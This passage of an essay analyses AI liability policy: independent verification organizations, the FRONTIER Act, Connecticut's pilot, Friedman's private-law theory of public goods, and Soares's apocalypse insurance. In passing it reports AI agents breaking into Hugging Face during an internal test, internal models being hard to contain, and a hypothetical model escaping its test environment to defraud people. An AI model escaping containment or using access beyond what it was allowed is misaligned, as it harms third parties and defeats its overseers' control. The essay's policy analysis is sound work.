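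Each of these developers would have to retain a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months. The IVO would send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer couldn't privately ask for a more favorable draft first. The developer would then have 14 days to submit a plan for fixing any faults, and the IVO would give an opinion on whether the plan was good enough.

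To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and disclose its sources of funding. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Commerce officials could order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, which is the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat measurements. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report every year on how independent the IVOs were.

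These are sensible safeguards, but the developer would still hire the IVO. The bill would also protect the IVO from almost any lawsuit over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths and serious injuries that victims could prove, by clear and convincing evidence, resulted from wilful misconduct. If an IVO carelessly cleared a model that then caused $2 billion of damage to hospital computers, the IVO would owe the hospitals nothing.

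The IVO's immunity presumably exists because no sensible firm would accept the job if one mistake could bankrupt it. But it leaves the IVO with little to lose except its licence and reputation. The verification section gives the developer no such immunity, an important difference from Ball's plan.

The bill defines a model's risk as acceptable when its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Like Friedman's notion of efficiency, this definition ignores whether the people bearing the risk get any of the benefit. In Friedman's model, the losers' agencies could have bargained for them, but under the bill the IVO and the Commerce Department would decide for everyone.

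Fathom, a non-profit that turned Ball's idea into model legislation, praises the bill for not requiring one particular testing method. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls it the most promising proposal yet for governing frontier AI.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July. The bill doesn't appear to have moved since.

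Connecticut has already passed a law, *Public Act No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Under it, the state's consumer protection department will run a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 and may approve up to five IVOs. Developers don't have to take part. A developer sued over an injury or damaged property can show the court its certificate, but only if the certificate covers that type of harm. The developer can't rely on the certificate in the state's own enforcement actions, or after acting recklessly, misleading the IVO or failing to make a change the IVO required.

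This gives developers a weaker reason to join than Ball's shield would, but it leaves victims more able to recover damages. A jury can still decide that a certified developer was careless, so the developer still bears some of the cost of the harm. A certificate from an IVO with a poor reputation may not persuade the jury much.

Hadfield wants government to decide how much risk is acceptable, and this is the decision she most wanted to take away from private bodies. Connecticut instead has each private applicant propose its own definition of acceptable risk, along with its own measurements and targets. The department can reject an application, and it agrees on the final terms with each IVO.

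The department can withdraw an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes the harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the IVO's methods were at fault. The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 18 months after the pilot starts. By then it may know whether developers want certificates and whether the IVOs do what they promised, but it probably won't know much about rare accidents.

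Other states have done less. California's SB 813 came closest to Ball's framework. It would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private organization accredited by the state's attorney general. According to Weil, it failed this session, though he expects similar bills to return. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the Illinois legislature has passed SB 315, which requires independent audits of developers.

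A federal law could override some of this. BillTrack50, a site that summarises legislation, reports that the FRONTIER Act would block state laws that put new duties on developers in areas such as auditing. That would probably block the Illinois requirement. Connecticut's pilot might survive, because it doesn't oblige developers to do anything.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the companies' promises under the White House Accord cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. In early December, the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The auditors are therefore due to start work before the companies have settled the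 standards.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. So the companies will choose their own auditors, and nothing in the accord forces them to keep one who is too critical. Of these arrangements, this one looks the most like the conditions that produced Gujarat's 7%. The companies may still hire good auditors, since the public and the government are watching, but a company that wanted a lenient auditor could probably find one.

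### Models that never leave the company

Ball expects a good certificate to be valuable to developers, because large companies, especially in regulated industries, will want reassurance before they hand work over to AI. That may well be true of models that developers sell. But a developer can also keep its most capable model for its own staff, perhaps to write code or help design the next model, and then no customer will ask to see a certificate.

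In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which supports this point.

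Hadfield also proposes a national register of frontier models, which buyers would help enforce. Businesses that bought an unregistered model would face penalties, much as employers do if they fail to check that a worker is allowed to work. The government could then stop a dangerous model from spreading by suspending its registration. This wouldn't do much about a model that its developer never sold. Hadfield leaves the question of purely internal use to the register's designers.

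Ball would leave developers fully liable for models they use themselves. His example, from 2025, is a model that escapes its test environment and starts defrauding strangers on the internet. This part of his plan passes the test of who bears the harm, as long as victims can identify the developer responsible and it can pay.

He would also prefer to regulate companies instead of individual models, so a certifier could look at everything a developer had built, including what it kept to itself. A developer that sold some models might accept this to get the shield for misuse, but one that sold none would have no reason to want the shield, because it would have no customers to misuse its models.

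The FRONTIER Act deals with internal use more directly. IVOs would have to assess the catastrophic risks of models that developers use only in-house, and developers would normally send the Commerce Department a summary of those risks every three months. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

But the bill's revenue thresholds would miss a developer that spent $20 billion of its investors' money on a model, kept it in-house and took in almost no revenue. It would not reach the $5 billion in sales that triggers the duty to hire an IVO, and it would be exempt from the quarterly summaries, which apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. The Secretary could still order it to stop, but would have to learn about the danger some other way.

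The pure version has a similar difficulty. The bystanders' agencies could bargain for a right to inspect a developer's models, but they would first have to know that an internal model existed, and the developer might be the only one who could tell them.

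## Harm spread over many people

If one agency bargained for the right to inspect a developer's models, the inspections would also protect people whose agencies had paid nothing. Friedman concedes that private law handles this kind of case badly. In *Anarchy and Efficient Law*, he finds it plausible that two agencies would settle on rules close to the best ones for their own customers, but not that a hundred agencies would bargain together and reach the result that was best for everybody. The rule between Ann and Bob may therefore suit their agencies' customers but be bad for Carol, who belongs to a third agency.

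By this argument, private law is efficient only where a rule has no net effect on outsiders. Friedman thinks a lot of everyday law comes close to meeting this condition. If Ann breaks a contract with Bob or assaults him, Carol is barely affected. He adds in a note that there is some effect on outsiders, since an attacker may not check which agency protects his victim. If Carol's agency has won harsh penalties for assault, the attacker may leave Bob alone as well.

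### Why nobody would agree to copyright

Friedman's main example is computer programs, which Ann writes and Bob copies. They consider a rule that would make Bob pay Ann $10 a copy. The $10 is a gain to Ann and an equal loss to Bob, so it cancels out. But Bob will make fewer copies. He might leave the program off his laptop, or skip another program worth only $5 to him, even though the extra copy would cost Ann nothing. The rule also requires somebody to keep track of the copies and go to court over them.

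The rule would give Ann more reason to write programs. But Bob's payments would raise her income only slightly, and he would be only one of many people who enjoyed any extra programs. The rule's costs outweigh the small part of the benefit that Ann and Bob get, so they don't agree to it. Everyone else who copies Ann's programs reasons the same way, so she may end up with no copyright at all, even if its total benefits to everyone would exceed its total costs.

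Agencies would do a little better, because an agency serving a tenth of the population would count a tenth of the benefit. Groups of agencies might also promise to respect the copyrights of each other's customers, as countries do by treaty. Friedman still expects too little protection, and possibly none.

He expects similar trouble with pollution. If Ann can sue Bob over his smoke, Bob will produce less of it, and her neighbour Carol will get cleaner air without having paid for it. So agencies may bargain for too few rights to sue. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that lawsuits will make AI safe. Weil, for example, argues that liability goes straight to the main policy problem, because developers create risks of catastrophe that other people bear. (He was answering three writers who wanted liability law mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrived.)

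### A hundred agencies and one precaution

Friedman doesn't apply his argument to AI, so this example is an inference, and its figures are made up. In this example, a precaution would cost a developer $300 million a year and prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year. That harm would be spread evenly over the customers of 100 agencies, so the precaution would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year to each agency's customers.

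Suppose first that each of a hundred agencies has its own agreement making the developer liable, and that victims can collect what the developer owes them. The developer can pay $300 million for the precaution or $1 billion in damages, so it takes the precaution. Spreading the harm over many people doesn't by itself prevent this result, because the developer's liabilities under the separate agreements add up without the agencies having to negotiate jointly.

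Getting those agreements is harder if none exists yet. The first agency to ask for one is asking the developer to accept an expected $10 million a year in damages, so the developer will want at least $10 million a year in return. It still won't take the precaution, because paying the damages is much cheaper. The two sides would exchange equal sums and also pay legal fees. The next 29 agencies would be in the same position. Only the thirty-first agreement would push the damages above $300 million and lead the developer to take the precaution, which would also protect the other 69 agencies' customers without those agencies paying anything. Every agency would prefer to be one of the 69, which is the same problem Friedman describes with pollution.

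The outcome therefore depends heavily on existing law. If the agencies took over American law, as Friedman thinks they might, strangers would start with a right to sue for carelessness. Any court that understood the figures would consider a developer careless for skipping a $300 million precaution against $1 billion of harm. The developer could try to buy out those rights, and a few agencies might sell cheaply, trusting the others to keep the developer careful. But once only 31 agencies still held their rights, each right would be worth its full $10 million, and the developer would find the precaution cheaper than buying out the rest. Agencies can therefore probably keep liability that they inherit, but they may never establish it if they start without it.

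Suppose that victims can't collect, perhaps because the harm is far larger than anything the developer owns. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, where any damages would bankrupt the developer. The agencies would then have to buy the precaution themselves. It costs $300 million and is worth $10 million to each agency, so none will buy it alone. If all hundred agencies paid $3 million, each would be $7 million better off. But an agency does even better if the others pay and it doesn't, so each waits for the others to pay.

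Hummel and Lavoie (1994) point out in *National Defense and the Public-Goods Problem* that one member of a group may gain enough from a public good to pay for all of it. An agency with 31% of the customers would gain $310 million from the precaution and might buy it for everyone. But Friedman's system relies on competition to keep agencies honest, and a more competitive market would be less likely to provide the precaution.

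### Claims too small to bring, and harm without a culprit

Victims may also go unpaid when many people each suffer a loss that is small compared with the cost of a lawsuit, and the threat of lawsuits may then do little to prevent the harm, even when the total is large (Korsmo, 2023). For example, if an AI agent costs ten million people $20 each, the damage totals $200 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $20.

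Friedman's agencies should handle this better than individuals do. An agency with a million of those victims among its customers has a $20 million claim, and it already employs people to pursue claims. American law mostly relies on class actions, in which a few lawyers sue on behalf of everyone affected. Oxford Law Blogs' *Aggregation by Acquisition* argues that class actions create problems almost as hard to fix as the one they solve, because the people running the case have interests of their own. It proposes a market in which investors buy people's claims and sue on their own behalf. Such a market would fit easily into private law.

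Somebody would still have to work out what each victim should get. Friedman's *More Justice for Less Money* starts from Cimino v. Raymark, in which a court resolved 2,298 asbestos claims with only 160 trials. The court sorted the claims into groups, tried a random sample from each, and gave everyone in a group the average award. Averaging underpays the badly hurt victims in a group and overpays the mildly hurt ones.

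Under Friedman's alternative, the victims' lawyer states what each victim should get, and the defence picks which claims to try. If the victims in the tried cases claimed $10 million altogether and won $6 million, every other victim gets 60% of what the lawyer claimed for them. If the lawyer exaggerates one victim's losses, the defence will pick that case, and the victim will win a smaller share of the claim, which lowers everyone's percentage. The lawyer therefore has a reason to keep the claims in proportion to the losses. Protection agencies could write this procedure into their agreements, and it would suit an AI accident that hurt thousands of people to different degrees.

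Pooling claims doesn't help when nobody knows whom to claim against. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, sorts them by whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act together and whether they mean to cause it. One such risk is that many AI systems interact in ways nobody expected. If trading agents from five developers set each other off and crash a market, each developer may be able to say truthfully that its own agents would have done no damage alone. Even when only one party is responsible, victims may not know who it is. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in until OpenAI came forward.

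Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a victim rely on evidence of how a product failed, without identifying the exact defect. This would help a victim who couldn't say what a model's developer did wrong, but only if the victim knew which model caused the harm.

In the example of the hundred agencies, the developer will take the precaution only if it expects to pay for more than 30% of the harm. Suppose victims bring claims for half of their losses and can prove the source in half of those claims. The developer then expects to pay $250 million, so it skips a precaution worth more than three times its cost. The agencies could agree that arbitrators should award four times the loss in proven claims, which would raise the developer's expected payment to the full $1 billion. But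 a developer that can't cover a huge loss couldn't pay four times that amount.

### The dam and the unanimous contract

Friedman discusses public goods at length in the chapter of *The Machinery of Freedom* on national defence, which he calls "the hard problem". He begins with an entrepreneur who wants to dam a river that floods many farms. Like a levee, the dam would also protect farmers who refused to pay. Governments usually solve this problem with taxes. Friedman objects that governments have no good measure of what the dam is worth to the farmers and often build dams that aren't worth the money.

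Friedman's own solution is a contract that takes effect only if every farmer on it signs. A farmer can't refuse and leave the others to pay for the dam, because his refusal stops it from being built. But the entrepreneur has to guess what the dam is worth to each farmer, and if he guesses wrong about one of them, the deal fails. A farmer who grows rice, for example, may like the occasional flood and sincerely refuse to sign. If the entrepreneur leaves him off the contract, his neighbours have a reason to pretend that they want to grow rice too.

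A contract like this gets harder to arrange as the number of people grows, and easier as the good becomes more valuable compared with its cost. If the dam is worth much more than it costs, the entrepreneur can list only the farmers he is sure of, charge them less than the dam is worth to them, and let the rest benefit without paying.

The unanimous contract looks fairly promising for the hundred agencies. An organiser could pick the 60 that worried most about AI and ask each for $5 million, on condition that all 60 signed. Each would get $10 million of protection, and the other 40 would pay nothing. An agency that wanted to avoid paying would say that its customers didn't think AI was dangerous, and it might be telling the truth. In a 2023 survey of over 2,500 AI experts, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the median respondent put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at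 5%, and a tenth put it at 25% or higher. When experts disagree this much, it is hard to tell whether an agency that makes this claim is sincere.

Friedman also suggests that the entrepreneur could quietly buy up the valley, build the dam and sell the land at a higher price. If the dam is worth more than twice its cost, he profits even if he can buy only half the land. An investor who owned a large enough share of the companies that an AI disaster would hurt might pay for precautions for the same reason. But an investor can't buy most of what people fear losing in a catastrophe, above all their lives.

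National defence is much harder to fund voluntarily than the dam. Defenders firing anti-missile rockets can't tell which incoming warheads are aimed at paying customers. A unanimous contract would need about 200 million signatures, and one secret supporter of the enemy could block it by refusing to sign. Buying all the land in the United States would cost around $100 billion in estate agents' fees alone, at roughly 1970 prices. However, Friedman put the cost of a minimal defence at $20 billion to $40 billion a year and its value at several hundred billion, so people would get something worth about ten times its price.

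### The insurer with no customers

Morris and Linda Tannehill, two libertarian writers, thought an insurance company could pay for defence. It would insure people against injury by foreign states and would spend money on the military to save on claims. Friedman replies that this company "would lose all its customers".

Suppose an undefended country faces a risk of invasion that costs each person $100 a year, and a military costing $30 a person would cut that cost to $20. An insurer that pays for the military has to charge at least $50. A rival that doesn't pay for it can charge $20, because the same military protects its customers. Everybody switches, the first insurer goes bankrupt, and the country is undefended again. Friedman concludes that the organisations that pay for defence would need a permanent endowment, so that they don't depend on customers who can leave.

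The same thing would happen to an insurer that covered the potential victims of AI. If a hospital's insurer paid a developer to take more care, or paid for a stockpile of vaccine against an engineered virus, hospitals with other insurers would be just as safe and pay lower premiums.

It could also happen to the 60 agencies that signed the contract. If an agency has a million customers, its $5 million comes to $5 each, and a customer who moves to one of the 40 other agencies saves the $5 and keeps the protection. Few people would move over $5, but more would if the precaution cost a hundred times as much. Friedman's 1996 essay seems too optimistic in assuming that an agency counts the benefits of copyright to all its customers when it bargains, because an agency can't charge for a benefit that its customers would keep after leaving.

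Liability looks better in this respect because only an agency's own customers get the damages it collects. That gives them a reason to stay, and any deterrence that protects other people is a by-product. Hummel and Lavoie describe a similar arrangement that the economist Mancur Olson noticed in large associations, which offer cheap group insurance only to members, although anyone can benefit from their lobbying.

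An insurer that covers the developer is in a different position from the Tannehills' company because a developer, unlike a foreign army, can buy liability insurance. The insurer then pays for the harm to everyone the developer is liable to, whichever agency or insurer those people have. A rival can't undercut that insurer by ignoring the precaution, because the rival would have to pay the extra claims itself.

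This holds only if the harm leads to claims. If claims covered only $100 million of the $1 billion in expected harm, the developer would save money by moving to a rival insurer that didn't require the $300 million precaution, and the careful insurer would be back in the Tannehills' position.

Another difference is that a handful of frontier developers could negotiate a contract with each other, while two hundred million citizens can't. Ben Gil Friedman (2025), writing for Lawfare, proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage to give them a reason to monitor one another. If OpenAI had to help pay for a disaster at xAI, it would take an interest in xAI's precautions. This would turn a public good for hundreds of millions of people into one for a few companies. In the pure version, though, the bystanders' agencies would first have to obtain the collective liability,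 and each would hope that another would pay for it.

Some protection against AI can also be sold to one customer at a time. Coyne (2020) challenges the usual view that defence is a single good for a whole nation, and describes real cases in which many independent groups provided their own. A hospital that fixes the flaws in its computers mostly protects itself, so it has a good reason to pay. Protection against an engineered virus is more like protection against the missile, since everyone who catches the virus can pass it on.

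### Whether politics does any better

Friedman's main reply is that governments face a worse version of the problem. In his essay *Market Failure* (2025), he imagines 5,000 men with spears facing a cavalry charge. If they all stand, most of them will live. But each man can see that his own choice will hardly affect whether the line holds, and that he is safer running. So they all run, and most of them die. A developer in a race has a similar choice, because if it slowed down alone, it would lose customers and might reduce the danger only a little.

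Friedman agrees that rational people can sometimes be better off when somebody restricts their choices. But he thinks people in markets usually bear most of the losses and collect most of the gains from what they do, whereas voters, politicians and judges almost never do. A voter who spends a week working out which candidate would handle AI better receives only a tiny fraction of the benefit to the country, so most voters sensibly don't bother.

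*The Machinery of Freedom* compares two ways of making $1,000 through politics. Friedman could campaign to repeal many laws that each cost him between a few cents and a few hundred dollars a year, or he could campaign for one new law that favours a small group he belongs to. The second is far easier, though it makes nearly everyone else poorer. Good law under a government is therefore a public good, and people get too little of it. Under private law, he argues, a customer who chooses a good agency gets the good law himself, so he has a reason to choose carefully.

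Friedman's argument that customers benefit from the good law they choose works for law against burglary but not for precautions against an AI catastrophe. Someone who picks an agency that pays for the precaution gets no more protection than a neighbour who picks one that doesn't. For this kind of rule, good law is a public good under both private law and government, so private law loses the advantage Friedman claims for it. He can still argue that governments would fail more badly.

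Hummel and Lavoie argue that small groups organise more easily than large ones, as do groups whose members each have a lot to gain. A group that wins a favour from the state also pays only for the lobbying, while taxpayers pay for the favour itself. They think a state will reliably defend itself but defend its citizens only incidentally. This suggests that a few AI developers with billions of dollars at stake will have more influence over AI law than the people their models might hurt. The FRONTIER Act fits this prediction reasonably well, as it has sat in committee since July.

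But the state's power to compel also helps small groups that want more safety. They only have to get a law passed once to make every developer comply, whereas a voluntary fund has to persuade people again each year. California and Connecticut have passed AI laws, though probably few of their voters had much reason to study the details.

Some economists who generally favour private property accept state action here. Lewin (1982), in *Pollution Externalities*, quotes Harold Demsetz, who concedes that efficiency can justify state action on national defence and clean air because excluding people who don't pay costs too much. Lewin doubts that officials could ever calculate the right amount of pollution and would rather hold polluters strictly liable. That is a reasonable answer for polluters who can pay, but it doesn't solve the problem of the uncollectible $1 billion.

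### Tips, charity and the Minutemen

Friedman also points out that people do pay for public goods voluntarily. They give billions of dollars a year to charity, and in wartime they have donated money and labour to their country's defence. They also tip taxi drivers they will never see again. He estimated taxi tips at about $150 million a year and all tips at about $2 billion, and took this as a sign that people might pay for a substantial fraction of national defence out of a sense of obligation.

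Friedman's figures are less encouraging than he suggests. All the tips in the country would have covered between 5% and 10% of the cost of his minimal national defence, and taxi tips alone less than 1%. He does fairly point out that most people care more about defence than about restaurant service.

Hummel and Lavoie point out that the Minutemen who fought the British at Concord could never have charged everyone who benefited, and neither could the abolitionists. They argue that if people were as selfish as the theory of public goods assumes, nobody would vote and society would fall apart. This is a good objection to the simple theory, because people do contribute to causes when their own share makes no visible difference. The non-profit now suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in is a small example.

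But these examples include only successes. As Hummel and Lavoie say, slavery had been one of the world's mainstays for thousands of years before the abolitionists defeated it. A voluntary movement that takes even a few decades may be too slow for AI. Friedman's most detailed plan for private defence is also slow. Over fifty or a hundred years, private institutions take over everything else that government does, and the state starts selling tax exemptions to whole communities. The communities set up permanent organisations to pay for the exemptions, and these organisations later join together to take over defence.

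### How slight the shortfall would be

Friedman accepts that private law may not supply enough of every public good. He would tolerate "a slightly less than optimal production of a few public goods" to avoid having a government that could expand into the 95% of life where he thinks it only does damage. He doesn't trust a government to confine itself to public goods, because almost everything has some element of public good in it. He gives his own book as an example, since it might make America a little freer for people who never bought a copy.

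This trade is sensible if the missing good is a dam. After a flood, the farmers can replant, and the next entrepreneur who proposes a dam will find them readier to sign. But people may not get a second attempt at preventing an AI catastrophe. The shortfall may also be large. When the hundred agencies fail to agree, they get none of the precaution, and Friedman thinks the same could happen to copyright.

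Part of his argument gets stronger as the stakes rise. If the same $300 million precaution prevented $100 billion of expected harm, the customers of each of the hundred agencies would gain $1 billion, so any one agency could pay the full $300 million and still leave its customers far better off. Cheap precautions against enormous disasters should therefore be the easiest to fund. But the agency would have to convince its customers that the danger was real and then keep them from leaving for a cheaper competitor. The larger benefit wouldn't make it easier to keep them, because customers who left would still be protected.

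If every other function of government were gone and only taxes could pay for an adequate defence, Friedman writes, "I would not try to abolish that last vestige of government." He would still consider it a criminal organisation, like bandits who rob the villages in their territory but keep worse bandits away, and he would go on looking for a voluntary replacement. The economist David Henderson (2009) admires the chapter as a case of an anarchist arguing against anarchism.

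By the same reasoning, Friedman could accept a tax-funded programme against AI catastrophes if no voluntary arrangement would work. He hasn't said so, and he would presumably worry that governments would use the programme to build dangerous AI of their own. His concession also covers less than a regulator would want. It would extend to taxing people to buy the $300 million precaution, since he reluctantly allows taxation for defence, but in his chapter on defence he never discusses a government's power to order the developer to take the precaution at its own expense.

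## Small chances of enormous harm: who may refuse the risk

Anyone who wants a developer ordered to take a precaution has to explain who has the right to object to the danger. In "Problems", another chapter of *The Machinery of Freedom*, Friedman asks how far such a right could extend. He is arguing against fellow libertarians who think everything follows from one simple principle, such as that nobody may start using force against others.

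### The revolver, the plane and the asteroid

Friedman imagines putting one cartridge in a six-chamber revolver, spinning the cylinder and pointing the gun at your head. Most people would agree that you may knock it out of his hand before he pulls the trigger. If shooting you would violate your rights, so would taking a one-in-six chance of shooting you. If the revolver had a million chambers, an absolute right not to be shot would still let you stop him, because it makes no exception for small chances.

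Such a right would forbid many ordinary activities. In Friedman's example, he takes off in a private plane that can fly a thousand miles. His instruments might fail, or he might fall asleep, and the plane might crash through somebody's roof. He can reduce this risk but can't eliminate it. If everyone may refuse any risk of death, he needs permission from everyone living within a thousand miles before he takes off.

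Friedman objects to the usual reply, that only significant risks count, because somebody must decide which risks are significant and the right itself gives no way to do it. If each potential victim decides, the pilot may never leave the ground. Anyone else who decides has to consider how likely a crash is, how bad it would be and what the flight is worth. They are then judging the rule by its consequences, which the absolute right was supposed to avoid.

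The asteroid case is about whether rights can ever give way. An asteroid will kill everyone tomorrow unless you steal a piece of equipment worth $100 from its rightful owner. Friedman answers, "I steal." He can't defend the theft as reducing total coercion, since an asteroid doesn't coerce anybody. He concludes that most libertarians value rights very highly but not infinitely.

Friedman doesn't think good results justify everything, either. In another case, a sheriff could prevent a mob from lynching three or four innocent suspects by framing one innocent man. Friedman would refuse to frame him, though he says he might do it to save a million lives.

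The asteroid argument would justify overriding a developer's property rights if that were the only way to save everyone. A developer who sincerely believed that its model would prevent some other catastrophe could use the same argument to impose a risk on everyone. Friedman avoids this problem by stipulating that the asteroid is coming and that the theft will stop it. When people object that the thief might be mistaken, he calls it an evasion, which is fair in a thought experiment. But most disagreement about AI risk is over how big the danger is and what would prevent it.

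### Forbidding a risk or charging for it

The law can protect people from a risk by letting them forbid it, which lawyers call a property rule, or by making somebody compensate them for it, which they call a liability rule. Under a property rule, a homeowner can refuse to sell a house however much a buyer offers. Under a liability rule, the victim of a car accident had no chance to refuse it beforehand but can claim damages set by a court.

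Charging for risk handles Friedman's pilot fairly well. Suppose, with invented figures, that people would accept $1 for a one-in-a-million chance of death. Pointing the million-chamber revolver at somebody would then cost Friedman $1. If his flight has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing one person on the ground, he owes ten cents, split among perhaps 100 million people. Nobody would bother to collect it, so he can take off without asking. At the same rate, the six-chamber revolver would cost him about $167,000, but most people would refuse that sum, and many would refuse any sum.

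So a right to forbid works well when a large risk falls on one person, and a charge is better when a tiny risk falls on many. Frontier AI fits neither case neatly because an accident could be as final as a gunshot, and the risk falls on even more people than the plane's does.

If anyone may forbid the development of frontier AI, one refusal among eight billion people stops it. Some people would refuse sincerely, and others would hold out for a huge payment. If protection agencies negotiated for their customers, fewer parties would have to agree, but probably still too many. If each of a hundred agencies had an independent 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is about 1 in 170. A single agency's refusal would also bind the customers of the other 99, who might have wanted the model.

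If nobody has the right to refuse a small risk of enormous harm, developers can impose it without anyone's consent. They might owe damages after a disaster, but a bad enough disaster would kill everyone who could claim them.

Friedman doesn't discuss this dilemma for AI, and his model doesn't seem to offer a good solution. His agencies make law by mutual consent, so 99 of them can't bind the hundredth. A state can hold a vote or let a judge decide, and enforce the result on everyone. People who lose the vote haven't consented to the risk either, but at least somebody has weighed their interests against everyone else's. Friedman would presumably worry about what else a government would do with the power to forbid. He raises a similar concern about military conscription, which he could accept in some conceivable emergency, but he thinks a government able to conscript people is much more likely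 to do it when it shouldn't.

### Soares's argument for apocalypse insurance

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares tries to avoid the dilemma by making developers pay in advance. Writing as So8res (2023), in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*, he argues that even a strict libertarian should want this. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People should pay for the harm they do to others. If a factory's lead dust endangers the child next door, the factory's owner should bear the cost.
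2. Someone who risks more harm than they can pay for keeps the gains if things go well and leaves other people with the losses if they don't. Soares considers this a form of theft.
3. Insurance normally solves the problem. Suppose a hundred people each have a 1% chance of doing ten times as much damage as they could afford. They can expect about one accident between them, so if each contributes a tenth of what they own, the pool will cover it.
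4. This doesn't work for the end of the world. An insurer would sell the policy for almost nothing, because nobody would survive to make a claim.
5. Developers should therefore pay people beforehand, as the price of risking their lives. If the risk is small enough and the developer expects to earn enough, both sides can gain from the deal.
6. AI developers are imposing a large risk on everyone and paying nothing for it, so they should pay or stop.

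Soares is right that ordinary liability insurance can't deal with extinction. His scheme could also fit the pure version of private law, because he imagines people agreeing not to trade with anyone who imposes risks they can't cover, and such an agreement would need no state. But he doubts that the world can organise this, so in practice he wants governments to enforce a shutdown. When readers complained that the scheme was vague, he replied that he was making a theoretical point about theft and wasn't proposing a policy.

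A reader commenting on *Apocalypse insurance* objects that a policy which pays out in advance isn't insurance. That is true, and what the payment is instead depends on whether people can refuse it. If they can turn the money down and stop the project, it is a price for their consent, and everyone has a veto again. The same reader says they would currently accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but wouldn't accept it for any amount if they already had $50 million. A single rich person could therefore block every developer. If people can't turn the money down, it is more like compensation for a compulsory purchase, and somebody else has to set the price.

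### How the charge depends on the estimate

This example uses the same invented rate of $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of death and assumes that the disaster would kill all eight billion people. The table gives the yearly charge for different estimates of the yearly risk.

| Estimated yearly risk | Owed to each person | Owed to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 | $80 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $800 billion |
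| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $80 trillion |

The frontier developers together could probably pay the charge at the lowest estimate and keep operating, but at the highest they would owe more than half of the world's annual output. Nobody could pay that, so the charge would work as a ban. Whoever chooses the estimate therefore largely decides whether to allow the technology. The table probably also understates the higher charges, since people tend to want more than ten times as much money to accept ten times the risk of death.

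Friedman's efficiency test, which compares what people would pay for a change with what others would pay to prevent it, gives similar results even if nobody is actually paid. AI development with a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 passes the test if its other effects are worth more than $80 billion a year, which seems plausible. At a risk of 1 in 100, they would have to be worth more than $80 trillion a year.

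One commenter used a forecast to calculate what AI developers would owe for the risk they create. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, put the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38%. The commenter valued the world at twenty times its yearly output, ignored the value of human life, and spread the cost over 77 years, which came to about $100 billion a year. The median expert in the 2023 survey mentioned earlier gave a 5% chance of an extinction-level event, which would raise the charge to about $1.3 trillion a year by the same method.

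### Who would set the probability

Several comments on Soares's post are about this problem. One points out that a Bayesian treats a probability as somebody's degree of belief, so there is no objective figure to charge for. A frequentist works from how often something has happened before, and has no data on AI apocalypses.

Soares suggests estimating the risk with prediction markets, in which people bet real money on what will happen. But anyone who bets on extinction and wins can't collect, so market prices would tend to understate traders' estimates of the risk. Similarly, an arbitrator who set the figure far too low would never lose business over the mistake, because extinction would leave no customers.

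Another commenter thinks a libertarian should dislike the idea, because part of the appeal of libertarian law is that courts enforce a few clear rules, which makes power harder to abuse. If officials can charge people for harm that hasn't happened yet, they can discourage almost anything by predicting that it will end badly. Someone else mentions people who would forbid gay sex because they expect God to punish the city for it. The best reply in the comments is that libertarianism has always depended on some shared view of what causes what, and on courts that people respect even when they disagree with a ruling. That reply is reasonable for lead dust, but AI experts don't share a view of the danger.

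Friedman's agencies wouldn't need an official probability of catastrophe if each could refuse the risk. An agency that expected a catastrophe could ask for more money to accept the risk than one that didn't, just as people who disagree about what a company is worth still trade its shares. But the most frightened agency would then decide for everyone. Charging for the risk instead would remove that veto but require an official probability, and it is hard to see how private law could avoid both the veto and the official probability.

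### Who would get the money, and what it would be worth

Soares would make developers pay everyone they put at risk. He would also make the charge reflect everything humanity might otherwise achieve in the universe, most of which would belong to people who haven't been born. Those people can't receive or refuse a payment. Parents would presumably have to accept payment on behalf of young children.

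Who receives the payment matters less if its main purpose is deterrence, because a developer that owes $80 billion a year has the same reason to be careful whoever gets it. It matters a great deal if the payment is supposed to show that people agreed to the risk.

The money is also useful only to people who live long enough to spend it. At a yearly risk of 1 in 100, most people who took the $10,000 would have time to enjoy it. One commenter argues that as the danger gets larger and closer, there may be no payment that people ought to accept.

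Some people might accept a risk without payment because they hope to benefit from AI. A commenter asks whether readers would take a 16% risk of death within ten years for a better chance of living more than a thousand years in good health. Someone old or seriously ill might accept an offer that a healthy twenty-year-old would refuse. A flat payment to everyone would overpay people who already want the technology and underpay those who dread it.

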